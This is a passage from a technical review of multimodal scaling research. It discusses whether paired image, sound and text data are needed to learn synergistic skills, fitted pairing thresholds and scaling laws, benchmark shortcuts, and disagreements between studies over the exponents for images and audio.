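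The scores are also noisy. The largest text-only model dropped from 40.3% to 36.0% during its last 25 billion training tokens, a bigger change than the final average benefit. But averaging the last four checkpoints still gives 42.1% for the joint model with the most multimodal data and 38.1% for the text-only model. The four-point benefit is therefore probably real, although the evidence that it grows is weak.

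It is also compatible with the finding that images do little for language overall. Few web pages involve finding a way through a maze, so getting better at this would hardly change perplexity. A four-point gain on one of the 16 text benchmarks raises their average by only 0.25 points. The largest joint model with the most multimodal data averaged 1.3 points higher than the text-only model, but the next size down averaged 0.6 points lower.

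Wu and colleagues haven't shown that the images caused the improvement. Their multimodal data includes captions and whole web pages, and the joint models learned to predict all of those words, which the text-only models never saw. Captions and illustrated pages probably contain more information than ordinary text about where things are, so the extra words might have improved spatial reasoning by themselves. Training a model on the same captions and pages with the images removed would show whether they did.

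## Can a model learn to combine modalities from unpaired data?

Unpaired data can improve a model's knowledge of what two modalities have in common, but it generally can't teach a skill that depends on combining them. In small experiments, models learned such skills only after training on thousands of pairs. Larger models sometimes need far fewer pairs, because they can convert one modality into language and combine the information there.

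### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Suppose a model sees one digit in a picture and hears another in a recording. What it needs from them depends on the question.

- If the two digits are always the same and the question is which digit it is, either source is enough. The information is redundant.
- If the digits differ and the question is only about the picture, the information is unique to the picture.
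- If the question asks for the last digit of their sum, the model needs both. Seeing a 7 leaves all ten answers equally likely, and so does hearing a 5. Together they give 2. The information is synergistic.

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010 and *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023) applied to multimodal learning, divides everything that two modalities reveal about an answer into these parts:

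I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

X₁ and X₂ are the modalities and Y is the answer. R is the redundant information, U₁ and U₂ are the information unique to X₁ and X₂ respectively, and S is the synergistic information. For the sum, S is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, and R, U₁ and U₂ are zero. S is different from synergy in joint training, where the term means a lower loss on a single modality.

*Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data* (2023) explains why working out S requires paired inputs. Labelled examples of each modality alone are enough to work out R, U₁ and U₂, but S depends on which inputs occur together. Suppose we had thousands of pictures and thousands of recordings, each labelled with the right sum but missing the other input. Every digit would appear with every answer equally often, just as it would if the answers were random, so no model of any size could learn from these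 data that the task is addition.

### The same data with more or fewer pairs

The scaling laws fitted to joint training have no term for pairing. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, by Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan, kept the amount of each modality and the number of training steps fixed and varied how much of the data was paired. With 32,000 images and 32,000 recordings, for example, a model could train on 64,000 unpaired examples, 32,000 pairs or something in between.

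| Task | What the model does | Network | Synergistic share of the learnable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Gives a four-digit answer based on digits in an image and a recording | 476,000 parameters, trained from scratch | 25%, by design |
| VQA | Answers questions about photographs | 5.3 million parameters, using features from an existing image-text model | About 6%, estimated |
| NLVR2 | Decides whether a sentence about two photographs is true | 210 million parameters, already trained on images and text | All of it, inferred |

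In Digits, the answer had four digits. One came from the image, one from the recording and one from either, and the fourth was the last digit of a sum.

More pairing lowered the loss on all three tasks, but partly just because every test example contained both modalities, which models trained without pairs had never received together. When Ma and Narayanan removed the irrelevant modality from the Digits tests, extra pairs stopped helping with the two unique digits and made the redundant one slightly worse, though the sum still depended on pairs.

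Unpaired data still helped models learn things that didn't require combining modalities. Adding 24,000 unpaired images or recordings to a small Digits dataset lowered the loss from 1.26 to 1.10 nats, but didn't improve performance on the sum. In VQA, unpaired data helped more when the model also had more pairs. Adding 124,000 unpaired questions lowered the loss by 0.92 nats with 128 pairs and by 1.20 nats with about 4,000. Unpaired data didn't help in NLVR2, where neither modality is informative alone.

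This fits the results of *Better Together*, in which Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025) improved image classifiers by also training them on text that wasn't paired with the images. For a simplified linear model, they prove that unpaired data from a second modality reduces uncertainty about the factors that both modalities reflect. They call the benefit "synergies", but in terms of the decomposition it comes from redundant information.

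### Models stay at chance until they have enough pairs

Under an ordinary scaling law, the loss starts falling with the first examples. On the Digits sum and on NLVR2, it stayed at chance until the model had enough pairs. Ma and Narayanan give this rule for the threshold:

n* = max(n_floor, r/k)

Here n* is the number of different pairs needed and k is the number of passes through the data. The model needs at least n_floor different pairs and must see at least r pairs in total, counting repeats. For Digits, the estimates are about 2,900 for n_floor and about 40,000 for r.

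With 10 passes, the model needs 4,000 pairs to reach 40,000 encounters. With 40 passes, 1,000 pairs would provide as many encounters, but the model still needs the minimum of 2,900 pairs. Beyond about 14 passes, further repetition doesn't reduce the number of pairs needed.

These values are hard to reconcile with other results in the same paper. With 40 passes and 32,000 examples of each modality, models began to learn the sum only at 16,000 to 32,000 pairs, depending on the type of network. In another set of runs with 40 passes, the threshold was 20,000 pairs when the sum made up half of the loss and 12,000 when it made up three quarters. The evidence that a threshold exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its formula.

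The threshold was also higher when the sum was a smaller part of the task, which suggests that models learn the easier parts first. *SynIB* (2026) similarly argues that models fit the clues in single modalities and may never learn how the modalities interact. It penalises a model for staying confident after one modality has been made unreadable, which improved accuracy on examples that require both. So a better training method might lower the threshold without more data.

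The order of the data mattered too. When all the pairs came first, the models learned the sum and then forgot it. When the pairs came last, the loss on the sum fell by only 0.15 nats, compared with 0.60 when paired and unpaired examples were mixed throughout. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* likewise reports that training on all modalities together works better than training on them one after another.

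In NLVR2, the threshold varied between runs. The median was about 2,550 pairs, but the fitted distribution implies that about one run in nine would still be at chance with 8,000 pairs. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that a model can't learn a task. These counts also exclude image-text pairs the network had seen before the experiment.

### A scaling law with four parts

Ma and Narayanan replace the single data term of the standard law with one for each kind of information:

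L = E + A/Nᵃ + L_R + L_U₁ + L_U₂ + L_S

Data from either modality lowers L_R, data from one particular modality lowers L_U₁ or L_U₂, and only pairs lower L_S. In the simplest version, each part falls as a power of the relevant amount of data. In the versions that predict best, the synergistic part has a threshold:

L_S = B/(1 + (n_p/n*)^γ)

B is the synergistic loss with no pairs, n_p is the number of pairs, and γ sets how sudden the drop is. The midpoint of the drop is n*, where half of the synergistic loss is gone. With an illustrative γ of 4, half of n* would remove only 6% of the loss, and twice n* would remove 94%.

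To test the law, Ma and Narayanan fitted it to runs with less than half of the data paired and predicted the results of fully paired runs. The best version had an average error of 3.2%, compared with 10.4% for the best earlier law after they added a pairing term to it. Most of the difference came from Digits, where the errors were 3.3% and 20.4%. Versions that lacked both the threshold and a discount for unpaired data when pairs are scarce did about as badly as the earlier law.

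The advantage was much smaller when the laws were fitted to small datasets and used to predict results on larger ones, with errors of 4.5% and 5.1%. These results are good evidence that pairing matters, but only weak evidence that the new law would predict larger training runs better.

The law can also be used to estimate how many pairs are worth buying. If a pair costs two or three times as much as unpaired data, the estimated best choice is buying only pairs for NLVR2, but a mixture of paired and unpaired data for Digits and VQA.

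### A smooth curve can hide a missing ability

Random guessing in Digits gives an average loss of 2.30 nats. The lowest possible loss is about 0.55, because Ma and Narayanan deliberately made 10% of the labels wrong. A model that has learned three of the digits but is still guessing the sum has a loss of about 0.98. By then, training has removed three quarters of the loss it can remove, and the learning curve has levelled off.

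More pairs would let the model learn to add, but fitting the standard scaling law to that curve would put E at about 0.98 and predict that more data would barely help. In a task like VQA, where only about 6% of the learnable information is synergistic, loss could fall nearly all the way before the model learned to combine the modalities. But a flat curve isn't evidence that a new ability is coming, since the curve would look the same if there were nothing left to learn.

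Total token counts can mislead forecasters for the same reason. A model can learn very different things from two datasets with equal numbers of image and text tokens if only one contains pairs. Making a dataset ten times larger by adding plain text does not bring the model closer to the threshold. This matters most for modalities such as touch or brain recordings, which are rarely paired with text.

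### Language can replace many of the pairs

A language model has already learned addition from text, so it doesn't need to learn it from unpaired digits. It only needs to recognise the digit in each modality, and it can learn that separately for images and for sound. The argument that unpaired digits can't teach addition therefore applies only to a model that must learn to add from those examples.

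Moseley, Reza and colleagues (2026), in *MSP*, used language to connect sound and vision. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on images with text and sounds with text, but never on an image and a sound from the same source. For each image, the model described what someone might hear, and for each sound, what someone might see. They then trained it on each real input together with the description it had written.

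On questions about musical performances, this raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.7%, although some of the gain came from extra practice at answering questions. The final model scored about 57% when it had just the sound or just the video, so it was using both. On OmniBench, a benchmark that combines images, sound and text, it scored 43.3%, compared with 56.1% for Qwen2.5-Omni, a model of similar size trained on paired data.

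Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Platonic Reasoning*, needed only 10 pairs of simulations and written descriptions to let a language model answer questions about physical simulations. They started with one network trained only on simulations and another trained only on text, and used the 10 pairs to fit a linear map between the two networks' representations. For each new simulation, they used the map to find the five closest written descriptions and gave these to the language model along with the question.

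This method scored 66.2, while the best vision-language model fine-tuned on the same 10 pairs scored 51.3. With five random descriptions instead, the score fell to 36.4, so the answers depended on the simulation. Balestriero and LeCun also used a few hundred other pairs to choose settings, so the method needed more than 10 pairs in total. That total was still well below the thresholds in Ma and Narayanan's experiments, because the language model had already learned enough physics to interpret the descriptions.

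Such a small number of pairs can be enough because separately trained networks already group things in roughly similar ways. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) matched images to captions without any pairs, but only coarsely. On average, their method ranked 15.4% of the candidates ahead of the correct match, compared with 0.06% for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs.

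Matching without pairs can also fail completely. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) tried to match one image network to one text network at a time. This failed in 68 of 105 attempts, but pooling several networks fixed all the failures. More unpaired data isn't always enough. The method in *SOTAlign* (2026) failed when it had only 100 pairs, even with a million unpaired images and a million unpaired texts. It improved most on a pairs-only method when it had between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs.

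### Do larger models show the same pattern?

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied the decomposition to 26 models with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters. They estimated the synergistic share, which is how much of each model's choice of answer depended on the image and the question together. On the two benchmarks that relied most on this combination, the share rose in nine of ten comparisons between a model and the next size up in its family, though two of those rises were less than one percentage point.

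Larger models therefore seem to combine modalities more. But Xiu and colleagues measured the information behind the models' answers, whether right or wrong, and did not vary the share of paired data. Their results can't show whether these models had to pass a threshold.

They also followed one model, LLaVA-1.5, through its training. Synergistic information stayed negligible while the model learned from captioned images and rose when it learned to follow instructions about images. Paired data may therefore be insufficient unless the task requires the model to combine the modalities. However, the caption stage trained only the connection between the image encoder and the language model. The later stage also trained the language model, which could instead explain the rise.

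Outside artificial tasks like Digits, estimates of synergistic information also depend on how it is defined. When the answer is "yes" only if two equally likely yes-or-no inputs are both "yes", three measures discussed in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) give 0, 0.19 and 0.50 bits. Ma and Narayanan estimated their figure for VQA by shuffling questions that had the same most common answer and measuring how much the loss rose.

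The Digits thresholds may not apply to frontier models. Ma and Narayanan trained small classifiers to predict a label separate from both inputs, whereas a generative model often has to predict one of the modalities, such as the caption of an image. Large models might need fewer pairs because they have already learned more. But they might need more pairs because synergistic information probably makes up a small share of their total loss, and in Digits a smaller share meant a higher threshold. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to train large generative models with different shares of paired data while keeping the amount of each modality fixed.

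## Do jointly trained models gain abilities or only lower loss?

Models that train on images gain abilities, but much of what they can do with images depends on what they first learned from text. Lower loss reliably goes with higher accuracy when models are very different, but it predicts accuracy poorly when they are nearly the same, as a joint model and its text-only baseline usually are. Larger models also do better on questions that require both an image and text, though this may be mostly because they are better at handling each separately.

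### Loss is a good guide only to large differences

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Law for Multimodal Large Language Model Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built 60 models that answer questions about images, with 50 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained some of the underlying language models from scratch and took others from published ones. They then added an image encoder, fine-tuned the models on examples that combine images and text, and tested 1,560 checkpoints on more than ten benchmarks. To predict accuracy P from training loss L, they used

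P = P_min + (P_max − P_min)/(1 + k·L^γ)

P_max is the accuracy at zero loss, and P_min is the accuracy at very high loss, when a model can only guess. Zhang and colleagues report an R² of 0.98, which means loss accounts for 98% of the variation in accuracy.

An R² of 0.98 is less precise than it sounds. Average accuracy in the from-scratch runs ranged from roughly 5% to 40%. If the standard deviation across checkpoints was 10 points (a value chosen for illustration), the typical error would still be about 1.4 points. Wu and colleagues' largest joint models differed from their text-only baselines by no more than that in average text score.

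The same reasoning may explain why Liew and colleagues found no consistent relation between caption loss and accuracy, since the losses they compared differed by only about 0.1 nats.

Accuracy can also change direction. In the from-scratch runs, every model size except the largest showed signs of overtraining as fine-tuning continued. The law that Zhang and colleagues fitted to these runs can't represent this, because in it more data always helps:

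P = A − B/N^α − C/D_text^β − E/D_image^γ

D_text is the number of text tokens in pretraining, and D_image is the number of tokens in the later fine-tuning on images and text. A is the average accuracy the formula predicts at unlimited scale. Its fitted value is 256.76, but accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the formula can't hold at that limit, though it may work within the range of the experiments.

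Zhang and colleagues nevertheless use it to estimate the best amounts of data for models of up to 10 trillion parameters. The estimated best ratio of image-text tokens to text tokens falls from 0.46 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 10 trillion. This is mild evidence against multimodal data becoming more important with scale, but the estimate extrapolates more than a thousandfold.

### Good vision models start with good language models

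The amount of text used to train published language models is often unknown, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a weighted combination of the language model's scores on commonsense, reasoning and logical inference. The resulting law accounts for 91% of the variation in average accuracy on image benchmarks.

Language scores affect this law's predictions far more than any other term. With the other terms fixed, raising the commonsense score from 60% to 70% adds about 17 points to the predicted accuracy on images. Using ten times as many parameters with the same language scores adds only about 0.1 points. Size still matters because larger models usually have better language scores, and on average it helps almost entirely in this way. On benchmarks of real-world, high-resolution images, size had a larger effect independent of language scores.

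In *What Transfers from Text to Vision?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea more thoroughly. They turned 34 language models from seven families into vision-language models, using the same image encoder, data and training procedure for each. They first trained only the connection between the encoder and the language model, on about 5 million examples, and then the whole model on about 12 million.

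They also tested the original language models on more than 200 text benchmarks and condensed the results into one capability score, S. Their law for average accuracy on 35 image benchmarks is

P = A·S + (B₀ − Bₘ·S)·ln D + P₀

Here D is the amount of multimodal training data. A sets how much a better language model helps from the start, which Li and colleagues call transfer. The bracketed expression sets how much the model gains from multimodal data, which they call absorption. If Bₘ is positive, better language models gain less from the same data.

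Li and colleagues fitted the law to 32 language models of up to 8 billion parameters and used it to predict the results of two versions of a 72-billion-parameter model. At the start of the accuracy curves, after about 12.5 billion multimodal tokens, the predictions were off by 1.9 points for the base version and 0.7 points for the version trained to follow instructions. The law also predicted results well for each of four model families when that family was left out of the fit. These predictions are much stronger evidence than a good fit alone, especially because Li and colleagues chose the weights in S to predict multimodal performance.

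According to the values fitted to base models, moving from the weakest to the strongest language model of up to 8 billion parameters adds about 14 points, while using ten times as much multimodal data adds about 4. The fitted Bₘ is positive, so this gain from data is smaller for stronger language models. It is about 4.3 points for the weakest model but less than 2.6 for the 72-billion-parameter one.

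If that decline is real, the gain from multimodal training shrinks as language models improve, but the evidence is thin. Including Bₘ reduced the average error only from 1.266 to 1.259 points among the models of up to 8 billion parameters. It helped more at 72 billion, where the base version's error fell from 2.37 to 2.06 points, but both models of that size come from the same family. Better models may also gain less simply because they already answer the easier questions correctly.

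Some text benchmarks had negative weights in S, which Li and colleagues interpret as evidence that developers have optimised for those tests without improving general ability. That may be true, but with over 200 overlapping benchmarks and only 34 language models, the sign of a single weight is weak evidence.

### Inheriting abilities from text isn't synergy

Both studies show that abilities learned from text carry over to images. This agrees with the more controlled experiments of Han and colleagues, in which more text training led to better visual reasoning. But neither study's law has a term for the effect of images on text, and in both studies the language model had finished its text training before it processed any images.

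The results support a forecast that vision-language models will keep improving as language models do. But they would look the same if images taught the model nothing about language, so they aren't evidence that developers will need images to make better language models.

Training on images and text from the start might give a different result. Li and colleagues suggest this as future work, since they tested only late fusion.

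### Many questions about images need only one input

Even a large gain on an image benchmark may not show that a model has learned to combine modalities. In *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026) tested this on 23 multiple-choice benchmarks. They ran each benchmark with the correct image and question, with the image swapped for a random one, with the question swapped, and with both swapped. Their main results come from a majority vote of three Cambrian-1 models, with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters.

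The models needed both inputs on only four of the benchmarks. On the others, they often scored far above chance without the correct image or question. With the wrong image, they scored 35 points above chance on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 26 points above chance on GQA. With the wrong question, they scored 41 points above chance on MMBench, a broad test of visual abilities.

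A model can answer without the right question because the answer options reveal so much. In one example, the picture shows two creatures, and the options are "competitive", "parasitic", "symbiotic" and "predatory". The model picks "symbiotic" even when the question asks where the giraffe is. Madaan and colleagues argue that benchmark designers have tried so hard to stop models from answering without the image that they have made it easy to answer without the question.

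Stronger models make the same mistake. Madaan and colleagues showed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a picture unrelated to the question and asked for the temperature of the air on a cold, rainy day. The options were "salty", "sour", "sweet" and "none", and both models chose "sour" to match the picture.

### Do larger models rely more on both inputs?

Madaan and colleagues also report results by model size for four benchmarks. Subtracting a model's accuracy with the better single input from its accuracy with both inputs gives one measure of how much it benefits from the second input.

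| Benchmark | 8 billion parameters | 13 billion | 34 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (is this object in the picture?) | 35 | 36 | 36 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| MMBench, Chinese version | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| MMMU (college-level questions) | 7 | 6 | 7 |

The benefit in points grew only on MMBench. On MMMU, accuracy rose by seven points between the smallest and largest models, but so did accuracy with the wrong image. The improvement could therefore have come entirely from text, but a forecaster who looked only at the normal score would take it for a multimodal ability improving with scale. The three models also use language models from different families, so size isn't the only difference between them.

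Newer models benefited more from having both inputs on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, even without being larger. The benefit was 6 points for the 8-billion-parameter Cambrian-1 from 2024, 14 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model and 16 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, both from 2025. On GQA it hardly changed. Most of the newer models' gain on MMMU-Pro came from using both inputs, though Madaan and colleagues worry that models are just getting better at exploiting single inputs.

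The evidence on scale is more favourable when studies measure synergistic information, which a model can get only from both inputs together. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated it for 20 vision-language models by replacing the image or the text with noise and measuring how the model's probabilities for the answers changed. The table compares the smallest and largest model of each family on MMBench.

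| Family | Parameters (billions) | Synergistic information (bits) | Share of all information used | Accuracy lost without the image (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 2 → 72 | 0.85 → 0.86 | 61% → 56% | 7.0 → 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 → 72 | 0.88 → 1.09 | 62% → 56% | 9.6 → 12.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2 → 32 | 0.72 → 1.22 | 59% → 61% | 9.5 → 12.7 |
| InternVL3 | 2 → 78 | 0.55 → 1.15 | 58% → 61% | 9.2 → 13.1 |
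| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 → 72 | 0.97 → 1.47 | 53% → 83% | 10.9 → 12.8 |
| Cambrian-1 | 8 → 34 | 0.05 → 0.62 | 3% → 42% | 3.4 → 5.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 → 27 | 0.17 → 0.15 | 9% → 8% | 1.3 → 0.9 |

Larger models tend to use more synergistic information, but they don't consistently depend on it more. The amount was higher in the larger model in six of the seven families, though only negligibly in Qwen2-VL, and its share of the total rose in only four. On MMMU, which depends more on expert knowledge, the share fell from 31% to 28% in Qwen3-VL and from 41% to 26% in LLaVA-OneVision, because the larger models used much more information from the text alone.

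These estimates are rough. POPE's answers are yes or no, so each can carry at most 1 bit of information, but the four parts that Fang and colleagues report for POPE add up to 1.26 bits in the largest LLaVA-OneVision model.

The two studies also report very different scores for models without the right image. For the 8-billion-parameter Cambrian-1 model, Fang and colleagues report 68% on MMBench with no image, whereas Madaan and colleagues report 27% on the Chinese version with a wrong image. A wrong image may mislead a model more than a missing one, and the two versions of MMBench differ. But the scores on POPE are also far apart, at 77% and 53%, and POPE pairs the same pictures with both "yes" and "no" questions to stop models from succeeding with one input. The trends within each study are therefore more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

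The training procedure may matter as much as size. When Xiu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 at two sizes on the same data, synergistic information rose more in the 7-billion-parameter model, while information from language alone rose more in the 13-billion-parameter one. Fang and colleagues increased synergy without changing model size, by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model with more weight on examples where it seemed to be missing a chance to combine the inputs and less weight on examples it could answer from text. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised the synergistic share from 67.5% to 73.9% and accuracy on MMStar, a benchmark designed to require images, from 62.0% to 64.3%.

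The same method failed on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, which already relied heavily on text. Its synergy hardly changed, and its MMStar accuracy was about two points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Harder tests of combining image and text

For *MIBench*, Miao, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote or collected questions that each come with a picture and a separate text. Some questions require only the picture, some only the text, and some both. In one task that requires both, the model has to apply a written rule to the scene in the picture. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rises with model size on all three kinds of question.

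| Parameters (billions) | Picture questions (%) | Text questions (%) | Questions that need both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54.7 | 56.0 | 37.8 |
| 7 | 59.6 | 58.9 | 45.0 |
| 32 | 63.6 | 68.1 | 51.3 |
| 72 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 56.4 |

In tests by Miao and colleagues, accuracy on questions that need both inputs rose by 19 points from the smallest model to the largest, more than on either of the other two kinds of question. It rose by 5 points between the two largest models, while the other two scores rose by less than 2. Miao and colleagues describe a plateau between 32 and 72 billion parameters and conclude that making models larger is not enough to improve how they combine modalities, but these gains seem more encouraging than that. Their conclusion fits the harder questions better, since even the 72-billion-parameter model got fewer than half of them right.

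However, a model could improve on these questions without getting better at combining text and images. To apply a written rule to a picture, it has to understand both the rule and the picture, so getting better at understanding either one helps. As a rough check, suppose that a model answers correctly only if it handles both parts, and that its chances of handling each are independent and equal to its scores on the other two kinds of question. Its accuracy would then rise from 31% to 45%, which is most of the observed 19-point gain. This calculation ignores guessing and differences in difficulty, but it shows why a rising score on combined questions doesn't prove that a model is getting better at combining text and images.

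Text still dominated when the inputs conflicted. Miao and colleagues paired each picture question with five different texts, some helpful, some irrelevant and some misleading, and checked whether the model gave the same answer every time. Commercial models were consistent on only about half of the picture questions, compared with about 80% of text questions paired with five different pictures.

### Sound and video are harder to combine

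Most of this evidence concerns images and text. Fang and colleagues also tested three models that process video, sound and text together. The test questions were about videos of musical performances, and 1,800 of them were chosen because answering them requires both sight and sound. One such question is whether the violin is playing the higher pitch.

| Model | Accuracy with video and sound (%) | Accuracy without sound (%) | Synergistic share of the information from video and sound |
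|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, 3 billion parameters | 52.0 | 50.0 | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, 7 billion | 62.0 | 58.0 | 13% |
| VITA-1.5, 7 billion | 57.8 | 56.2 | 10% |

Removing the sound lowered accuracy by only two to four points, even on questions that supposedly require it. The models got most of the information for their answers from the video. The larger Qwen model used sound somewhat more than the smaller one, but two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend. Accuracy can therefore rise with size even if a model makes little use of an added modality.

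### Are models that learn images and text together any better?

Nearly all the models above started as language models. MIBench also includes two families, Emu3 and Chameleon, that were trained on images and text from the start.

| Model | Images from the start? | Picture questions (%) | Text questions (%) | Questions that need both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon, 7 billion parameters | Yes | 29.1 | 39.6 | 37.1 |
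| Emu3, 8 billion | Yes | 40.4 | 47.5 | 30.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | No | 48.7 | 44.7 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion | No | 60.3 | 62.8 | 44.7 |

Chameleon also did not improve with size on the questions that need both modalities. Its 30-billion-parameter version scored 34.8%, about two percentage points lower than the smaller version.

Miao and colleagues suggest that combining modalities early harms a model's abilities in each one, but the comparison can't show this because the models also differ in their data, training and architecture. When Liew and colleagues controlled for the data, early fusion looked like the better choice for large models. Chameleon also did slightly better than LLaVA-1.5 on questions that need both inputs, though it did worse on the other two kinds. If early training prevented models from combining modalities, one would expect Chameleon to do worse on the questions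 that need both.

A fair test compares the joint model with a matched text-only model. If the two perform equally well on text benchmarks, joint training has not degraded performance. That would let a developer offer one model instead of two, but it would not be synergy.

Wu and colleagues made this comparison, and their average text scores are evidence that performance on text did not degrade. They also found a gain in spatial reasoning, which is the best candidate for a new ability in text, although the images may not have caused it.

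Commercial models' scores can't replace such a comparison. On a smaller version of MIBench, Gemini 3 Pro Preview correctly answered 81% of the questions that need both text and pictures, compared with 61% for the best open model. Each score rests on only 100 questions, but the difference is too large to be mostly chance. Gemini's lead was also large on text questions (87% against 73%) but small on picture questions (72% against 68%). Miao and colleagues suggest that its advantage in combining the two comes mainly from being better at text. That would make it another case of inheritance. But without a text-only version of Gemini for comparison, the scores can't rule out that training on images helped make its text abilities so strong.

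## Can trends from a few modality pairs be extrapolated?

Scaling laws fitted to a few pairs of modalities can predict the loss of a somewhat larger model trained on the same kinds of data, but they are unreliable for other modalities and for models hundreds of times larger. Studies of the same modality report different rates of improvement with scale, and a modest error in one fitted constant can change the scale at which synergy is predicted to begin by a factor of ten.

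### Researchers have tested few combinations

Aghajanyan and colleagues studied seven modalities, which form 21 pairs. They fitted their law to seven of those pairs and tested its prediction for one, speech and text, at 30 billion parameters. None of the seven pairs included images without captions, and only one included molecules. Every joint run split its data evenly between two modalities, so the fitted constants may not apply to a mixture that is mostly text. The study did not include video or robot actions.

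Forecasts about multimodal learning usually concern models trained on many modalities at once. Aghajanyan and colleagues note that their law is a sum of terms, which makes it easy to extend to more modalities. But adding up pairwise terms assumes that a third modality doesn't change how the first two interact. For example, video and still images might each help a model learn about objects, but if the model learns the same things from both, the combined benefit would be smaller than the sum of the two.

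Khandelwal and colleagues come closest to testing this. They trained models of six sizes on five mixtures of text, images and audio, for a total of 30 runs. Their law has only pairwise transfer terms, yet its largest error on any run used to fit it, including these 30, is 2.2%. Interactions among all three of these modalities therefore probably have only a small effect on the loss. That effect could still be as large as the ones that matter here, because the law's typical error for text is about 0.02 nats, and images often change text loss by no more than that. All 30 runs had the same share of text, so only the balance between images and audio varied.

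Coverage is poor partly because the experiments take so much compute. Khandelwal and colleagues used about 300,000 GPU-hours for three modalities. Adding a fourth would raise the number of pairs from three to six and the number of three-way groups from one to four.

### The same modality scales differently in different studies

Published rates of improvement for the same modality differ too much between studies for researchers to measure a rate once and reuse it. The table shows the size exponent a from three studies. A higher a means faster improvement as models grow.

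| Study | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghajanyan and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Shukor and colleagues | – | 0.30 | – |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

With ten times as many parameters, the size term for images falls by 26%, 50% or 68%, depending on the study. At those rates, going from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters would leave 41%, 13% or 3% of the term. Which modalities improve fastest with model size also differs between studies. In the first study, audio improves fastest and images slowest, and in the third the order is exactly reversed.

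These exponents don't all describe the same task. Aghajanyan and colleagues measured how well models predict the tokens of images without captions. Shukor and colleagues' models output only text, so their exponent describes predicting words, often with the help of an image. Khandelwal and colleagues combined both tasks in one loss. They also counted all the parameters of an MoE network, whereas the other two exponents come from dense networks. The 2023 constants may also describe perplexity instead of loss.

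Some of the spread is probably estimation error. When Khandelwal and colleagues refitted their law to subsets of their model sizes, the exponent for images ranged from 0.33 to 1.10. That range, from a single study with one set of data and one tokenizer, is wider than the range across all three studies.

### Should audio models get more parameters or more data?

The disagreement about audio affects how developers would spend their compute. In *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026) trained 64 models on a mixture of 95% transcribed speech and 5% plain text. They found that the best amount of data grows faster with compute than the best model size, while Khandelwal and colleagues found the opposite. The next table uses the standard formula to show what the exponents from three studies imply for 1,000 times as much compute.

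| Study | Audio tokens per second | Network | Increase in model size | Increase in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aghajanyan and colleagues | 50 | Dense | 20× | 49× |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 40 | MoE | 70× | 14× |
| Manakul and colleagues | 100 | Dense | 15× | 67× |

Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of Manakul and colleagues because their own models were MoE networks and because their filtered recordings may contain more information per token. Manakul and colleagues attribute their result to how little information each audio token contains, since a second of speech takes 100 audio tokens but only about 4 text tokens. Both explanations are plausible, but neither team changed one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

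The number of tokens per second can't be the whole explanation. If a tokenizer simply cut the same speech into 2.5 times as many equally informative pieces, the constant B in the data term would change but the exponent would not. Either the content of the tokens or the data and the network must also matter.

Manakul and colleagues showed how much a model's performance depends on what its audio tokens capture. Their tokenizer produces eight tokens for each short slice of sound. The first mostly captures what someone is saying, and the other seven capture details such as the voice and background noise. With the same compute, a model trained on only the first token of each slice scored 72.1% at telling real spoken words from invented ones, while a model trained on all eight scored 59.0%. The model trained on all eight was better at noticing when a voice or background changed partway through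 a recording, scoring 70.1% against 67.3%. Part of the gap on words may arise because a fixed number of tokens covers eight times as much speech when only the first token is used.

A claim such as "audio needs more parameters than data" describes a particular combination of tokenizer, dataset and network. In *Scaling Law Hypothesis for Multimodal Model*, Sun and Guo (2024) proposed a law that corrects for how strongly each tokenizer compresses its data, but they ran no experiments. Their formula also treats tokens from all modalities as equally valuable. Khandelwal and colleagues describe their work as a framework for fitting a new law to each setting. They expect the ranking of models and mixtures to carry over better than the numbers.

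### Text helps speech, but the benefit depends on the training

Speech is a useful check on the results for images, because it too has far less data than text and much the same content. A 2024 scaling law for speech-only models, by Santiago Cuervo and Ricard Marxer, implied that these models learn language more slowly than text models and need about three times as much data.

Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*, found a very different trend when they started with existing text models and trained them on a mixture of speech, text and passages that switch between the two. Under the speech-only law, the optimal model for 2 × 10²⁰ operations has 463 million parameters and is trained on 72 billion tokens. Maimon and colleagues' best model with the same compute had 7 billion parameters and was trained on only 4.2 billion tokens,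 just over half of them speech. It was the largest model they tried, so the best size might be larger still.
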